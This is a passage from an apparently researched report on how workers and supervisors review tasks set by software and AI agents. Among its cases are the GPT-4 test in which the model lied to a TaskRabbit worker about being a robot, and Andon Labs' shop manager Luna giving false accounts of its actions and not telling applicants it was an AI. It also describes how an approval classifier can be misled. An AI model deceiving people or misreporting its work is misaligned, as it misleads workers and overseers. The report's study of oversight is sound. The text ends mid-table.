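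| Authority to refuse | Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of prescriptions and reminders 1% (Tang and colleagues) | Compared, but not at random |
| No penalty for delay | A delivery worker says that cancelling an order lowers his rating | Not tested in any of these studies |

To review an unexplained task, a supervisor needs independent information more than she needs time or authority. Even with an hour to spare and full authority to refuse, she could only guess whether valve 12 is the right valve. She could refuse every unexplained task, but the app can hold them all without her. With a permit register and a drawing of the pipes, she could find a wrong valve number in a couple of minutes, even on a busy day. A plant could test this in a simulator by giving the register to only half of the supervisors.

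The last condition is the easiest for a manager to overlook because it doesn't appear on any screen. If a supervisor's bonus depends on finishing jobs on time, each refusal puts that bonus at risk, while most careless approvals have no consequences for her. Controlled tests are unlikely to detect this effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are largely conceptual, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

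### Letting software review first

A plant could also have a classifier examine every task and send people only the doubtful ones. The 1,053-tester experiment supports this, and so do data from Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded those sessions for harm, and 6.3% of the ones with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the ones where the classifier handled approvals. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own settings and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

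Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. If a classifier did equally well on 100,000 work tasks, of which 200 were harmful, it would stop 166 harmful tasks and 399 good ones. A reviewer would then read 565 tasks instead of all 100,000, and about three in ten of those 565 would be harmful.

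But the result depends on whether she can release those 565 tasks. If she can, and she approves harmful tasks as readily as Anthropic's testers did, she would release 143 of the 166 harmful ones. Together with the 34 that the classifier missed, 177 harmful tasks would go ahead. If she had reviewed all 100,000 tasks herself with the same catch rate, 173 would have gone ahead. The classifier would have saved her a great deal of work without making the plant any safer.

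She would probably be more alert if she saw fewer requests and more of them were bad, but Yan tested a similar arrangement and found no such improvement. A model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participants. They spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with about eight in the group that approved everything, but still blocked only 53.9% of the excessive actions.

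Claude Code avoids some of this by not asking the user about every blocked command. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The program switches to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A plant could do the equivalent by keeping a blocked task on hold until somebody supplies a reason that the reviewer can look up, so that her approval alone can't release it.

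The table of testers suggests that having people check the tasks the classifier allows would add little. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. So people tended to miss the same commands as the software, and the two together would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, up from 89.0% for the classifier alone. A reviewer with information the classifier lacks, such as a view of the pump, might catch many more.

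Automated review also has trouble with unexplained tasks. Anthropic designed its classifier to compare each action with what the user had asked for. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. The technician's message doesn't include the original request, so a classifier given only "close valve 12" would have no more information than the supervisor.

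Anthropic had a similar problem when one agent passes work to another. The first agent's instruction looks like a user's request to the second agent, so every task appears authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the work is delegated, while the user's own words are still available. In the valve case, that is when the planning agent splits up the pump repair. The classifier also ignores the agent's own explanations, so that a persuasive one can't lead it to a bad decision.

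Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to design attacks that would find the classifier's weak points. Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7% of these attacks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A plant could follow his advice by giving the work app no authority over alarms, so that only the control room could silence one.

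## Field trials in hospitals, emergency dispatch and factories

A nurse who takes a telephone order for a drug is in much the same position as the technician with the valve message. Someone else has decided what she should do, she may not know why, and a mistake could kill a patient. Researchers have tested nurses in this position and have run trials in which doctors, emergency dispatchers and factory workers did tasks from their real jobs.

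### Two telephone orders

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses in American hospitals. A stranger telephoned each nurse's ward, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Hospital rules did not let doctors order drugs by telephone, and Astroten was not on the list of approved drugs. The researchers had invented it, and the capsules were harmless. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them.

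The caller had said he was on his way to see the patient and wanted the drug to be working by the time he arrived, which explained the hurry but not the dose.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, every nurse heard the same scripted instructions, and about half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, notes that nearly all the nurses in the study who only read about the situation said they would not have given the drug. A company could get an equally misleading answer if it used a questionnaire to ask technicians whether they would challenge a suspicious task.

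In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a similar experiment with Valium, a drug that nurses knew well. Their nurses could also talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 complied, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards from Get Revising.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Invented, so unfamiliar | Valium |
| Could nurses consult colleagues? | No | Yes |
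| Nurses who complied | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the comparison can't show which change produced it. About half of the nurses who complied in the first study had missed the overdose, and knowing the drug might have helped them. The rest had noticed it and gone ahead anyway, so they may have needed a colleague's support more than information. Rank and Jacobson dealt with both problems at once, more than a decade after the first study.

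The two studies are therefore encouraging but weak evidence for letting workers query an order. They didn't test whether giving reasons helps, because neither varied what the doctor said the drug was for. A colleague who says "that's far too much Valium" gives the nurse a second opinion and some support for refusing, but the colleague doesn't know the doctor's reason either. The technician at the plant has no colleague beside her when the message arrives. The plant could tell her what valve 12 cools and let her delay the task while she calls the control room.

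Researchers would struggle to get permission for the first study today. According to Get Revising, the nurses could not give informed consent and some were very distressed. Relations between doctors and nurses have also changed since the 1960s, so the result of 21 out of 22 does not reliably predict what would happen in a modern hospital, and even less so in a chemical plant.

### The reason on a prescription

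Doctors often prescribe a drug without writing down what it is for, called the *indication*. Safety guidance tells staff to get five things right: the patient, drug, dose, time and route into the body. In *Incorporating indications into medication ordering*, Schiff, Seoane-Vazquez and Wright (2016) want to add the indication as a sixth.

Other people can check an order against its indication. In *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications*, a pharmacist points out that allopurinol sounds like haloperidol. Allopurinol treats gout and haloperidol treats psychosis, so the word "gout" on the order would expose a mix-up. A medical student in the same study adds that the right dose of the antibiotic doxycycline may depend on whether the patient has an infection, malaria or acne. Similarly, the words "pump 3" on a work order could help the technician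 check the order if she has a drawing that shows which valves serve that pump.

*Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (Garabedian, Wright and colleagues, 2019) reports that safety organisations have recommended for nearly 40 years that prescriptions include the indication, which is the reason for the drug. It lists several reasons for the slow progress, including lack of time, badly designed software, confidentiality and uncertainty about whether the extra step is worth it. This uncertainty is reasonable, because much of the support is opinion. The review *Including the Reason for Use on Prescriptions Sent to Pharmacists* found that pharmacists and doctors generally like the idea, but some of its evidence comes from interviews about the errors they think the practice would prevent.

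In *Assessing the effect of providing a pharmacist with patient diagnosis*, Warholak, Rupp and colleagues (2014) studied one pharmacist who checked a health centre's electronic prescriptions for four weeks without diagnoses and then for four weeks with them. The share of prescriptions that led to an intervention fell from 3.9% to 1.0%.

The figures don't show that the pharmacist caught more errors. Warholak and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis cleared up confusion and saved the pharmacist from contacting prescribers unnecessarily. In the cost rule for human confirmation, this would be a fall in *f*, the share of good tasks that a reviewer wrongly stops. But doctors may also have made fewer mistakes because they had to write a diagnosis, or a plausible diagnosis may have made the pharmacist less suspicious of bad orders. We can't tell these explanations apart from intervention rates alone.

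There is even less evidence about nurses. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 studies and found very little research on ward nurses, although they check, prepare and give the drugs.

Two studies in the review measured how often doctors made errors, and both found improvements. Garabedian and colleagues tested a system in which doctors start with the patient's condition and the software suggests drugs. The error rate was 5.5%, compared with an average of 29.7% for two commercial systems. In the other study, orders for meningitis drugs had an error rate of 19.8% when doctors used a ready-made order for the condition and 43.2% when they didn't. Doctors in both studies also got help choosing the drug or the dose, so stating the reason for a prescription can't explain all of the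 improvement. The same is true of the newer tool in Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024), *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, because it also calculates doses.

The review by Feather and colleagues also describes a study in which some prescribers apparently typed nonsense into a compulsory reason field to get past a system for approving antibiotics. Junior doctors often copy out orders without necessarily knowing what the drugs are for, and senior staff may press them to get around the approval.

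In another study, 94.5% of orders had an appropriate reason when doctors picked it from a list of approved reasons, compared with 74.6% when they typed it. But the odds that the reason was accurate were only a quarter as high with the list. Some doctors may have picked a reason that justified the drug but wasn't the patient's real condition, and others may have clicked on the wrong line. A reviewer who saw only the orders would find the reasons from the list more convincing, although they were less likely to be true.

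### Asking the prescriber for a missing reason

Some hospitals already use software that alerts prescribers when a drug order has no recorded reason. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) studied one such system at a university hospital in Chicago. The software showed a message when someone ordered any of certain drugs for a patient with no listed medical problem that the drug treats. The prescriber could add a condition, cancel the order, or click "OK" and continue.

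Of 127,458 messages, 176 (about one in 724) led a prescriber to correct a mix-up between similar drug names. More than half of these mix-ups were between two forms of one drug, fluticasone. So nearly all the orders with a missing reason were free of this kind of mistake, as the plant manager would expect. But a message that takes a few seconds to answer can be worthwhile even at that rate if some of the mistakes are serious.

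*Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports a test of similar messages in two US health systems. The researchers looked for orders that a prescriber had started and abandoned. They counted an abandoned order as a wrong-patient error that the prescriber had caught if the same prescriber ordered that drug for someone else within ten minutes, and as a wrong-drug error if the prescriber ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient.

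| Errors caught before signing, per 100,000 orders with no matching condition | Before the messages | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 156 | 276 |
| Wrong drug | 280 | 373 |

Together, these increases amount to one more caught error for about every 470 such orders, though some of these may not have been errors. In the Chicago study, 731 abandoned orders fitted a similar pattern, but two clinicians who read the patients' records confirmed only 176 as mix-ups. Lambert left out one common source of false matches but otherwise relied on the pattern. The messages had no effect on how often prescribers signed an order for the wrong patient and then withdrew it.

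Neither study can separate the effect of asking for a reason from the effect of the interruption. Galanter and colleagues suggest that the message forces prescribers to take a brief "time out", which gives them a chance to notice the mistake. A message that only delayed the order by a few seconds might have prevented some of the same mistakes.

In both studies, the person giving the order caught the error. This suggests the work app should check with the requester before it refers the task to a supervisor. If Dana Ruiz in maintenance had to select the equipment that valve 12 serves, she might notice that she had typed the wrong number. An intruder using her account would select pump 3, so someone else would still need to check the request.

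Having to give a reason may also discourage people from giving bad orders. Feather and colleagues describe a randomised trial of three ways to reduce needless antibiotics, one of which made doctors justify their choice in writing. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in the groups given these measures, but it also fell by 11 points in the control group.

### Alerts during emergency calls

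In Copenhagen, software analyzes emergency calls and estimates, second by second, the likelihood that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether its alerts helped the dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Whenever the software detected a possible arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

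The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. Their main comparison covered the 654 that turned out to involve a cardiac arrest and met their other conditions.

| | Alert hidden | Alert shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 336 | 318 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 304 (90.5%) | 296 (93.1%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.70 minutes | 1.72 minutes |
| Dispatcher started giving CPR instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

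None of these differences was statistically significant. The counts are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in recognition to a 7-point rise, so the alerts may have helped a little. But the timing suggests dispatchers made little use of them. They recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after it would have appeared when alerts were hidden.

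The software gave no explanation for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. No dispatcher in the trial received an explained alert, so the trial cannot show whether the lack of explanations caused the disappointing result.

Other causes are at least as plausible. More than four in five alerts were false, which gave dispatchers good reason to doubt them. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have sent about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest they recognised. Blomberg and colleagues also concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised nine in ten of these arrests, which left little room for improvement.

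Giving a reason for the alert might still have helped, because a dispatcher can check it by questioning the caller. If the alert quoted the caller's words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", the dispatcher would know what to ask about. To test this, researchers could randomly assign calls to a hidden alert, an alert with no reason or an alert with a quotation. They should also measure how dispatchers respond to false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues left calls with false alerts out of their main comparison, so it can't show whether the alerts dispatchers ignored were the false ones.

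### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, compared the same AI advice with and without an explanation. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect. An AI system scored each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either the score alone or the score with a heat map, a coloured overlay that marked where the AI detected a possible fault. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

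The last two rows of this table are calculated from the researchers' figures. The difference is the *d − f* measure from the earlier section on experiments, applied here to the AI's verdicts.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
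| Correct AI verdicts overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 79.9 | 95.5 | 30.1 | 32.9 |

The factory workers found more defects, overruled more of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overruled it less often, without taking any longer. The radiologists did not find more lesions with the heat map. They agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and became only slightly better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy still rose by 4.7 percentage points, because the AI was usually right.

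The heat map may have been easier for factory workers to check than for radiologists. Senoner and colleagues gave both groups of workers a photograph of a faultless product, so a worker could compare the marked spot with the photograph and see that a component was missing. Radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lung, and still had to judge whether a marked shadow was a lesion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about checkable explanations, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

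The results for wrong verdicts also depend on very few images. Judging by its published accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The heat maps might have been unusually helpful or unhelpful on those ten images. In both experiments, 14% of the images contained a fault, which is more than these workers and radiologists would normally see. People may search less carefully when faults are rare.

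*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a more recent review, also found that explaining the AI's output or communicating its uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

### Which trials isolate the reason

A trial can isolate the effect of a reason only by changing the reason and keeping everything else the same. Most of these studies also changed something else, or did not vary the reason at all.

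| Study | What differed between the groups | Does it isolate a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The two nurse experiments | Familiarity with the drug, access to colleagues, and the decade | No, neither varied the reason |
| Diagnosis on prescriptions (Warholak and colleagues) | What the pharmacist could read, what doctors had to write, and the month | No |
| Prescribing from the patient's condition (Garabedian and colleagues) | The stated reason, suggested drugs and the design of the software | No |
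| Messages about a missing reason (Lambert) | A request for a reason, an interruption and the passage of time | No |
| Cardiac-arrest alerts (Blomberg and colleagues) | Whether the dispatcher saw an alert | No, it isolates the alert |
| Heat maps (Senoner and colleagues) | Whether people saw the heat map | Yes, for this kind of explanation |

Even the heat map showed people where to look as well as giving them a reason. It also explained the AI's verdict on a board, whereas the technician wants to know what her task is for. None of the trials gave workers the same orders with and without a stated purpose and counted how many of the bad ones they refused.

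A hospital could run such a trial with nurses in a simulated ward, where some orders contain planted errors. Doctors would write the reason on every order, but the software would show it to only a random half of the nurses. All the nurses would have the same drugs, deadlines and access to colleagues. Having to write the reason would affect both groups equally, so any difference in how many errors they caught would come from reading it.

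## Audits, interviews and case reports from AI-directed work

The evidence about people who already take work from software comes from audits of job listings, interviews and reports of single cases. A hospital trial can compare nurses who see a reason with nurses who don't, but it can't show what these workers are told. An audit shows what requesters post, but not what happens once a worker replies. Interviews show how a few workers experience their jobs. A case report shows that something can happen, but not how often. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes the same limit for demonstrations of what AI agents can do.

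### What RentAHuman's listings contain

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a site where AI agents could hire people. About two weeks later, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 listings then public for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Each listing had an account code showing how it was posted. People using the website posted 204 of them, and the other 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software, either a direct connection for programs or MCP, a standard that links AI agents to outside tools.

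This doesn't mean that AI agents wrote a third of the listings, because a person can post through a software channel and a program can operate the website as a person would. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but someone could have written them beforehand and had a script post them.

Workers had no reliable way to tell the difference. The site labelled the requester "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Names were also unreliable, because the account with 20 listings had posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

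A listing gave the task, pay, place and any conditions, but it didn't have to give the goal behind the task. One automated system posted jobs that involved phoning a public library, asking for its opening hours and sending the answer to an address where software would collect it. The worker would have read the same words whether the requester was updating a map or preparing a fraud. The technician with the valve message has the same problem, although a call to a library is much less likely to hurt anyone.

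Some listings were plainly abusive, offering money for help with fake accounts, impersonation, gathering information on people or places, and inflating social media followings. Mehta and Deshkumar labelled the listings separately and agreed on most of them, but they report conflicting totals for abusive listings, with 35 (about 12%) in their breakdown by type of abuse and 51 (about 17%) in their test of screening rules.

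That test used seven simple rules, which looked for certain words or for unusual combinations of low pay and many vacancies. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), of which only one was harmless. They would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these 303. A requester could also avoid them by changing a few words. They might still be useful as a low-effort first filter, since the site appeared to have no screening. But rules that look for suspicious wording can't catch a task whose wording is innocent, such as the call to the library or "close valve 12".

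Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend accurate labels for requesters, warnings on risky types of task, and human approval for listings that exceed a risk threshold based on price, category and number of vacancies. They don't propose requiring requesters to state what a task is for.

### What workers have to prove

While requesters could stay vague about themselves, they often wanted a lot of evidence from workers. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779. Two people independently recorded 13 features of each listing, and a third settled their disagreements. These were some of the results:

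| What the listing required | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation or description | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| A photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| A video | 26.6% |
| Use of an online account | 24.4% |
| Work, availability or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

Some of these requirements may have been the task itself. If a requester wants a picture of a shopfront, the photo is both the work requested and the proof that it was done, and the study didn't separate the two.

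Nearly a third of the listings required workers to prove their identity, but workers still couldn't verify who was hiring them. By May, 87% of the listings were labeled "human" and 9% had a label for an agent or bot. The labels had become more varied since February, but users or the platform assigned them, and they couldn't be confirmed from the public data. In December 2026, RentAHuman's home page instructions were for requesters to specify the task, the location and the proof they needed, and to review the proof before releasing payment. The instructions didn't mention telling workers the purpose of the task.

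YeckehZaare also compared the 72 listings with an agent or bot label with the 676 labelled human. Three-quarters of the agent listings required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, against 55.3% of the human listings. YeckehZaare presents this difference as a hypothesis to test on new listings. It might mean that agents ask more of workers, but YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and many of them were for research fieldwork, which usually requires going somewhere.

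### What the audits leave out

Neither audit counted how many listings stated a purpose. The listing for walking in circles in Porto gave none, but nobody has measured how typical it was. A future audit could easily measure this by recording whether each listing states the task's purpose, names a person responsible for it, and gives the worker something to check.

Even that audit would miss what requesters and workers tell each other in private, including what workers asked and whether they got an answer. A requester who posts one vague sentence may explain everything to the person who gets the job, or may lie to them. Public listings also don't show who was behind an account.

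Little hiring seems to have taken place on RentAHuman. The 303 listings from February had room for 12,049 workers, because a single listing could have hundreds of vacancies. Requesters had filled 295 of these places (2.4%) by one of Mehta and Deshkumar's figures, and 0.8% by another. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings collected in May. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé in October that most listings came from humans who run or use agents. So RentAHuman is good evidence of what a marketplace for agents allows, but it is not good evidence that many people already work for agents.

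The site had far more workers than jobs. In December its home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles, and in February the typical listing had drawn 29 applications. Someone competing with 28 others may be reluctant to ask awkward questions, though neither audit could test this.

Workers also risked doing a job without being paid. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled, which Mehta and Deshkumar interpret as a sign that many requesters take the work and disappear. But a listing could look the same if the requester closed it without receiving any work, and one unpaid application doesn't show how common the practice is.

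### A worker who asked

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a test of GPT-4 that a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, ran before the model's release. During the test, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle, and the model lied in its reply.

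The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. The worker solved the puzzle.

The worker had noticed something odd and asked about it before doing the task, as a safety trainer would recommend. The answer was relevant, short and plausible, but it was false, and the worker could not check it. The true reason was in the model's written reasoning, which only the testers saw. Later tests of faithfulness have found similar differences between what models write in their reasoning and what they tell users.

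This exchange shows that a right to ask isn't enough if the requester is the only source of the answer. A label verified by the platform would have answered the worker's question without relying on the model. On RentAHuman in February 2026, a worker who looked for such a label would almost always have found "human". The exchange can't show how often agents lie to workers today, because it was a single case with a model that is now old, in a test where people set the task and helped the model along.

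### A shop with an AI manager

The workers at Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, know that their manager is an AI. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. Most public information about the shop comes from the lab, through journalists, and the lab benefits from the attention.

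Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless asked. Luna explained that mentioning this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". An applicant who asked would apparently have got the truth, unlike the worker in the GPT-4 test. But people ask only if they already suspect they are dealing with an AI, so an employer that waits to be asked will leave some applicants uninformed.

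The shop also made it unclear who was in charge. Andon Labs held the lease and employed the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, but Andon Market's home page called it San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique and was signed "Luna, Owner". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes the lab's launch announcement: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." A worker with a complaint would therefore need to contact the lab, which the website didn't present as the owner.

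Luna's statements about its own actions were unreliable. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about signing the lease and ordering products. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so some details may be wrong. According to RetailWire, NBC News found that Luna had claimed the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and had booked an early-morning internet installation without checking whether anyone could be there. The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if anyone could come in.

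Staff also had a problem when Luna was offline. In June, two visitors tried to buy something, but the employee in the shop couldn't serve them because nobody had authorised him to accept any form of payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks to get two mugs, which arrived broken. Workers can safely hold a task for confirmation only if they can reach a person who is able to confirm it. The delay was only a nuisance in a gift shop, but a similar delay at a chemical plant could leave a pump without cooling.

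### Who dismissed the worker?

In August 2026, Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The entry in OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI manager firing someone. The sequence of events gives people a much larger part:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy and later lost track of it. It went no further than warnings and extra training.
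2. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the employee was still a good fit.
3. Luna suggested a formal warning, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.
4. The lab gave Luna further guidance, and Luna recommended dismissal.
5. People at the lab considered the legal and ethical implications and carried out the dismissal.

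The final review is weaker evidence of human oversight than it appears, because the reviewers worked for the company that had started the process and given the guidance. Depending on what the guidance was, they may have been confirming their own view. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. In June he had described the lab's businesses as having no human decision-makers, but The Next Web points out that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt.

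Even so, the employee could have received a good answer to "why?" The lab had a written policy and a record of shifts, both of which the employee could have checked. A complete answer would also have mentioned that the lab asked for the review and that Luna first suggested only a warning. These accounts come from the lab's side and don't include what the lab told the employee.

### Staff who talked back

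One employee working under Luna told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, because his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". Bloomberg News' *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Felix Johnson, who leads the shop's staff, helped start a programme to show local artists' paintings, with Luna's approval. These workers have guaranteed pay and a human employer, so a courier whose next order depends on a rating might describe software management very differently.

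The closest case to the valve message comes from a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona as its manager. Willison (2026) quotes the lab's account in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode.

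The baristas knew the task's purpose, which was harmless. The danger was in the method, so a rule that flags only tasks without a stated purpose would have missed it. The baristas caught the mistake because they knew about eggs and ovens and could tell their manager it was wrong. The technician could be just as free to object and still not know that valve 12 cools a heat exchanger.

### Explaining decisions made by software

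Some workers have to give reasons for software's decisions as well as receive them. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs where software scheduled or steered the work, including two crew members at a multinational chain and a recruiter. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, and the participants demonstrated the systems as well as talking about them. The researchers sorted the systems into three roles:

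| Role of the software | Who decides | What workers wanted from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The doctor | A way to check the advice against their own judgement |
| Arbiter (banks) | The software approves or refuses a loan | Reasons and options they could pass on to the customer |
| Manager (scheduling, hiring and similar work) | The software sets what people are expected to do | The criteria, and how the system treats people over time |

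The bank employees were in the most awkward position because they had to explain the software's loan refusals to customers in person without being able to see how it had reached them. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." He and his colleagues wanted to know which factors had affected the decision and what a customer could change.

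Two branch managers also described customers who went bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters. They thought these circumstances should matter, but the software gave them little opportunity to add this information or correct the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker remains responsible for a decision the software made. A supervisor who has to confirm an unexplained valve task is in a similar position.

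Workers managed by software had to justify departing from its instructions but not following them. The recruiter said that once the system had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". A flag for unexplained tasks would shift the burden to the requester, who would have to give a reason before the task could continue. Without such a rule, a worker who doubts an instruction has to argue against it with less information than the system has.

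Some questions were about patterns rather than single tasks. One crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar. He guessed that the software put faster or better workers there, but he couldn't find out. Explaining one day's assignment wouldn't have answered his question, because he needed to see several weeks of assignments and the rule behind them. He also had fewer reasons to talk to managers and colleagues, and he missed those conversations. When software replaces a manager, workers can lose the person they would have asked about their assignments.

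The supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that when people ignored the system, it "breaks everything for everyone else". He may well be right, because a schedule can depend on steps that an individual worker doesn't see. But that is also a reason to tell workers what depends on their task, since they are less likely to treat an instruction as arbitrary if they know a colleague is waiting.

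Nearly all the evidence for each of the software's roles comes from a single field, so the study can't separate the role from the industry. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common these experiences are. The interviews are older than the paper's date suggests, because they came from the same sessions as a study published in 2024. Participants described the loan and scheduling systems of that time, not the agents companies use now.

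### The explanations workers designed

In that earlier study, *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), the same 16 people designed the explanations they would like. They first chose the five kinds of question most important to them from a prepared list. Then they built answers from a deck of cards, which covered what an explanation contains, what form it takes, when it appears and whether the worker can reply. They could also make their own cards.

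A radiologist made two versions of one explanation. Experts would get a short list of alternative diagnoses on request, while trainees would automatically get causes and examples and could ask follow-up questions. The loan officer wanted to change details of an application and see whether the decision changed, which would have given him something to tell a refused customer. The recruiter wanted detailed explanations when a system was new and brief ones once people were used to it.

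One crew member designed something close to an escalation. When the software's confidence was low, it would summarise what it had done and what was blocking it, then let a worker step in. This would give a reviewer much more information than a bare request for approval. Like other triggers based on low confidence, though, it could miss the valve message.

Nobody built these explanations or tested whether they helped people catch mistakes. The experiments with placebo reasons suggest we shouldn't assume they would. Since the same people took part in both studies, the designs can't independently confirm the interview findings.

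The deck may also have influenced what people asked for. Its content cards covered performance figures, causes, examples and the effect of changing an input, but none was specifically for the purpose of a task or the name of the person who wanted it. The participants may not have missed these cards, because a doctor knows what a diagnosis is for and a loan officer knows why the bank checks an application, but the person who walked in circles in Porto might have made cards for both.

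## What laws and courts require

Most of the new laws on software-directed work give a worker a right to reasons for decisions about her, such as why an app chose her or suspended her account. They don't entitle her to know what a task is for. Some older safety rules do, but only for certain kinds of dangerous work.

### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed of the new laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. This one covers companies that organise paid work at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. It doesn't cover the technician at the chemical plant, because her employer isn't a platform.

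| What the worker gets | Which decisions it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
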